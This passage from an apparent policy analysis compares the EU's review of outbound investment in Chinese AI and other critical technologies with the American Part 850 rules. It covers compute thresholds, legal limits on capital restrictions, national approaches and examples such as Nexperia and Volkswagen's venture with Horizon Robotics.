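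The review also covers investments made through foreign vehicles and existing subsidiaries, and assets that a company transfers gradually. It applies to people and companies resident or established in the Union. A French citizen who runs a fund in Singapore is therefore outside the review, whereas an American in the same job is a US person with duties under Part 850.

### Which AI companies it covers

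The AI list is much narrower than the American one. It includes generative AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. It also includes generative systems of any size trained largely on biological data or designed for use in biotechnology, space or defense.

The EU's general threshold is the same as the one for an American prohibition, but the EU has no lower band like the one in which the Treasury requires a notice. The differences appear in systems already familiar from the American rule.

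| System | Part 850, on purpose and compute | European review |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 operations | Prohibition | Covered |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 operations | Notice | Below the threshold |
| xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, 6 × 10^23 operations | Notice | Covered because of its biological data |
| Noematrix's software for controlling robots | Probably notice | Probably not covered |

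The threshold is poorly suited to a review that goes back to 2021. The first model to pass 10^25 operations was probably OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. For the first two years under review, no released system was large enough to count, so an early investment in a future Chinese leader would qualify only if officials judged it by what the company built later. The Recommendation contains no instruction on this, but it refers to technology and know-how "related to" the listed systems, which a determined official could read broadly.

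The figure does have one practical advantage in Europe, because officials can learn about a Chinese model's compute from its developer without relying on an investor who wants the deal to go ahead. The EU's AI Act requires a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to notify the Commission if training took more than 10^25 operations.

### What governments should ask about know-how

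An American investor's notice to the Treasury covers money, shares, votes and board seats. The Commission wants governments to collect much the same information, along with details of any contractual arrangements for research and development, intellectual property licenses and the movement of key personnel. These arrangements are closer to the channels that carry technical know-how. If a Belgian chip designer buys 20 percent of a company in Shanghai and lends it six engineers for a year, the engineers probably transfer more know-how than the shareholding does. The review would still miss informal help, such as introducing a founder to a customer, because it seldom appears in a contract.

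The Commission then asks governments to judge each deal's risk by considering how mature the technology is, where it sits in the supply chain, how it might be used, and whether the target country already has it. If Chinese companies can already do what the European investor might teach them, blocking the deal achieves little. Part 850 does not consider whether the target country already has the technology, because it classifies deals by what the Chinese company does rather than what the investor adds.

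The Commission wanted to know whether European investments "accelerate or increase" the development of critical technologies in countries that could use them against the Union's security. Biden had found in his order that American investments could have this effect, but the Commission treated the question as open for European ones.

### From the 2023 strategy to the Recommendation

The EU took up the idea in its economic security strategy of June 2023. The Council of the EU's *European economic security* lists the four kinds of risk in that strategy: fragile supply chains, leakage of technology, threats to critical infrastructure and economic coercion. Outbound investment falls under leakage of technology. In July 2023, a month before Biden signed his order, the Commission set up a group of national experts to study outbound investment.

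In October 2023, the Commission named ten critical technology areas and chose four for urgent risk assessment, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank: AI, semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology. In January 2024, it published a white paper on outbound investment, one of five initiatives on technology and security, and invited comments. The resulting Recommendation did not keep biotechnology as a separate area. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to add biotechnology to the American program in 2026.

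The experts found that member states did not systematically collect data on individual outbound investments or review them for security risks. Governments had figures for total investment abroad, but these cannot show whether a fund also sent a director or an engineer.

Respondents to the consultation agreed on the need to assess the risks, but much less on new controls. The European Policy Centre's *Economic security tools* calls outbound review the most controversial part of the January 2024 package. BusinessEurope, which represents companies across the continent, was skeptical and thought the public debate had been cut short. The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, rejected the idea outright.

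Both groups argued mainly that export controls and the screening of inbound investment were already sufficient. They were partly right about joint engineering, because EU export rules cover some technical assistance as well as goods. But the European Policy Centre, a think tank, sees a gap, much as American officials did, because hostile actors can obtain sensitive technology without anyone exporting it.

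Businesses could also say, correctly, that the Commission had not shown any harm. This was partly because data were missing. Nobody could count the dangerous deals without a reporting duty, which made such a duty hard to justify. The Recommendation was an attempt to solve this problem without new legislation.

Senior officials were cautious too. Agence Europe's *Valdis Dombrovskis advocates targeted approach to economic security* reported in mid-2024 that Dombrovskis, then the trade commissioner, had promised companies he would look for "the right balance". Sabine Weyand, the Commission's top trade official, warned that viewing everything in terms of security would make Europe less efficient and more vulnerable.

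### Why the Union moves slowly

Under the EU treaties, each member state is solely responsible for its own national security, while the Union is responsible for trade policy. Restricting investment for security reasons involves both, so any EU law would probably first face a dispute over who has the power to write it. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* describes progress toward a common mechanism as gradual for this reason.

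The treaties also protect investors by forbidding restrictions on the movement of capital between member states and, unusually among the EU's economic freedoms, between member states and the rest of the world. A European fund could therefore challenge a national ban in court, and the government would have to justify it. An American fund objecting to Part 850 has no comparable general right to invest abroad.

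Governments may restrict capital to protect public security, but not for purely economic aims, and the EU's Court of Justice requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. Investors must also be able to tell when a restriction applies. In 2000, in a case brought by the Church of Scientology in Paris, the court ruled against French rules that required prior approval for foreign investments threatening public security, because the rules described those investments only in general terms. A European government that copied the proposed American ban (Part 851) would face both objections. It would have to explain how a Chinese AI shopping assistant, for example, posed a serious threat, and perhaps also how investors could identify an AI developer.

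Some EU-level restrictions on capital movements to non-EU countries need member states' unanimous agreement. The Commission treated inbound screening as trade policy, which usually needs only a qualified majority, and it might avoid the unanimity requirement by doing the same for an outbound law. Governments would still have to agree on many points. Calcara and Doppen (2026), of the Brussels School of Governance, warn that national differences over investment screening and export controls could fragment the single market and weaken Europe's bargaining power. If only Germany restricted investment in Chinese AI, a Berlin fund manager could avoid the restriction by setting up the next fund in Luxembourg.

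### What has come of the review

Member states were to name a contact point by 15 March 2025, send a progress report by 15 July 2025 and send a comprehensive report by 30 June 2026. Dechert says they submitted the progress reports in July 2025.

*Strengthening EU economic security*, published by the European Commission and the Union's foreign policy chief in December 2025, states that Europe must be ready to accept economic costs for the sake of security. It lists the outbound Recommendation among existing tools, but its long list of new measures includes no outbound instrument.

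The Commission was more worried about foreigners obtaining technology inside Europe. It said certain countries and businesses were seeking European know-how through acquisitions, research cooperation, reverse engineering and espionage. One of its new measures would identify start-ups at risk of a hostile foreign takeover and help them find European investors. The Commission also wanted attention paid to the risks that foreign workers in strategic sectors and foreign students in science and engineering might pose. This is closer than Part 850 to how some of DeepSeek's researchers acquired their skills, though the Commission proposed no particular restriction on such workers or students.

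In *Role of trade in strengthening the EU's economic security* (2026), a resolution of 16 June, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a framework for screening outbound investment "as soon as possible". The request came two weeks before the member states' reports were due. Parliament also wanted the framework to be proportionate and based on evidence, which is hard to achieve on that timetable.

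Parliament took a broad view of how know-how leaves Europe, mentioning licensing, contract manufacturing and the relocation of research as well as joint ventures and new factories. It separately raised concerns about "hire-and-license-out" arrangements, in which one company hires another's staff and licenses its technology instead of taking the other company over. One of Parliament's reasons for acting was that such transfers may weaken Europe's industrial base. Protecting that base is largely an economic aim, which by itself would be a poor legal ground for restricting capital.

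On 26 June the Union published updated screening rules, Regulation (EU) 2026/1386, which are easy to confuse with this review. The European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) explains that they require every member state to screen investment coming into the Union. They do not restrict Europeans from buying shares in Chinese companies.

The comprehensive outbound reports were due four days later. Governments send them to the Commission and to one another but need not publish them, and little about their contents seems to have become public by early December. Dechert wrote before the deadline that the Commission would use the reports to decide whether a policy response was needed, and that no details of a possible mechanism existed yet. No proposal for an outbound law appears to have followed.

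The reports may be uneven because the Commission let each government decide whether investors had to provide information. Investors with an embarrassing deal have the least reason to volunteer information, so a country that relied on voluntary reporting and found nothing alarming has learned little. It could also be hard to tell a country with few risky investments from one that did not look for them.

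Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner who signed the Recommendation, defended Europe's export controls as effective in late November and insisted there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). He was responding to an American bill that could hit ASML, the Dutch maker of chip manufacturing equipment. The Commission has given no similar assurance about investment.

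### National positions

Germany's government has been more open to outbound investment measures than German industry has. In its July 2023 China strategy, the government wrote that such measures could be an important supplement to export controls and inbound investment screening. It did not commit to any particular rule, and a different coalition has governed since May 2025.

The European Policy Centre's *From firefighting to strategy* counts France and the Netherlands among the more active governments on economic security, because they have protected strategic assets and invested in chips and quantum technology. These policies do not show how far either government would go in restricting its own investors' activities abroad.

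The Dutch government has tried to stop know-how from leaving through a company's owner. On 30 September 2025, the economy minister used a 1952 law to gain power over decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. He cited signs that important technological knowledge and production capacity might leave Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, carmakers warned of shortages, and the minister suspended his order on 19 November. Nexperia makes simple chips, not AI, but the case suggests that enforcing restrictions on transfers to China can be most disruptive when the company already depends on factories there.

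The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and is not part of the review. It has no general outbound program either, but its National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review both purchases of British companies and deals that give someone control or use of certain assets, including source code, algorithms and trade secrets, if the asset has a sufficient link to Britain. In 2024 the government added guidance on how the act can apply to outward investment, such as a British company's transfer of technology to a joint venture abroad.

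Ministers had already used the act this way in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They thought the technology, which combined a camera's sensor and processor, could have military uses. Neither the university nor the company was investing in the other.

The British and American approaches therefore each cover some know-how transfers that the other misses. For example, a London fund can probably buy shares in a Beijing developer that has no business in Britain, as long as it transfers no British assets to the developer. The fund's partners can then advise the founder as much as they like.

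### Evidence first or restriction first

The European Union collected data before deciding what to restrict, roughly as CSET had recommended to the American government in 2023, whereas the United States restricted investments before it had good data on them. If European governments did the work properly, they should know more about research agreements and staff movements than the US Treasury can learn from the notices it receives.

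So far, though, the American program has produced clearer public evidence, mainly because its reporting is compulsory. The Treasury has reported about 100 notices and one penalty, while the European results are largely not public. The two approaches are less opposed than they look, because a notice requirement can gather evidence without blocking investments. European governments could adopt such a requirement nationally, even if the United States drops its own for AI under Part 851.

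If the theory that investors pass on know-how is right, waiting has a downside, because advice cannot be withdrawn once a company has it. The member states' reports were due three years after the EU presented its strategy, and a Chinese start-up could have had a European investor's help throughout that period.

Acting early also has drawbacks, especially when the rule is broad. The European review may show that most European investors in Chinese AI bring little technical help, in which case a ban would mainly have cost them money. It may also identify a few kinds of deal that do transfer know-how, such as research agreements with shared staff, which would allow a narrower restriction. Both findings depend on honest and fairly complete reports.

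### What European money could replace

If the United States bars its investors from funding a Chinese developer and Europe does not, European investors could replace them. The available figures suggest that European venture funds have not been large investors in Chinese AI. CSET's count for 2015 to 2021 leaves only about 150 deals for all investors from outside China and the United States, including those from Europe, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states.

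Part 850 also limits European funds that American firms control or that depend on large American limited partners. A European fund without such ties could invest freely, but a Chinese founder can usually raise money at home. A better reason to choose a European investor would be to gain customers in Europe or introductions to researchers in Paris, Zurich or London.

Large European companies may matter more for know-how transfer than venture funds. In 2022 Volkswagen's software arm agreed to form a joint venture with Horizon Robotics, a Beijing company that makes chips and software for automated driving. Volkswagen planned to invest about €2.4 billion in the partnership, and engineers from both companies would develop driving systems together. Few venture funds could offer that kind of joint engineering.

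The AI part of the European review probably does not cover Volkswagen's venture with Horizon, because driving software is not normally a generative system trained with more than 10^25 operations. The semiconductor part might cover it because Horizon designs chips. Officials would also have to consider which way know-how was moving, since Volkswagen wanted a Chinese partner partly to improve its own software for Chinese drivers. Part 851 would forbid an American carmaker from forming a similar venture with a private Chinese developer of driving software, even if the American company expected to gain more know-how than it shared.
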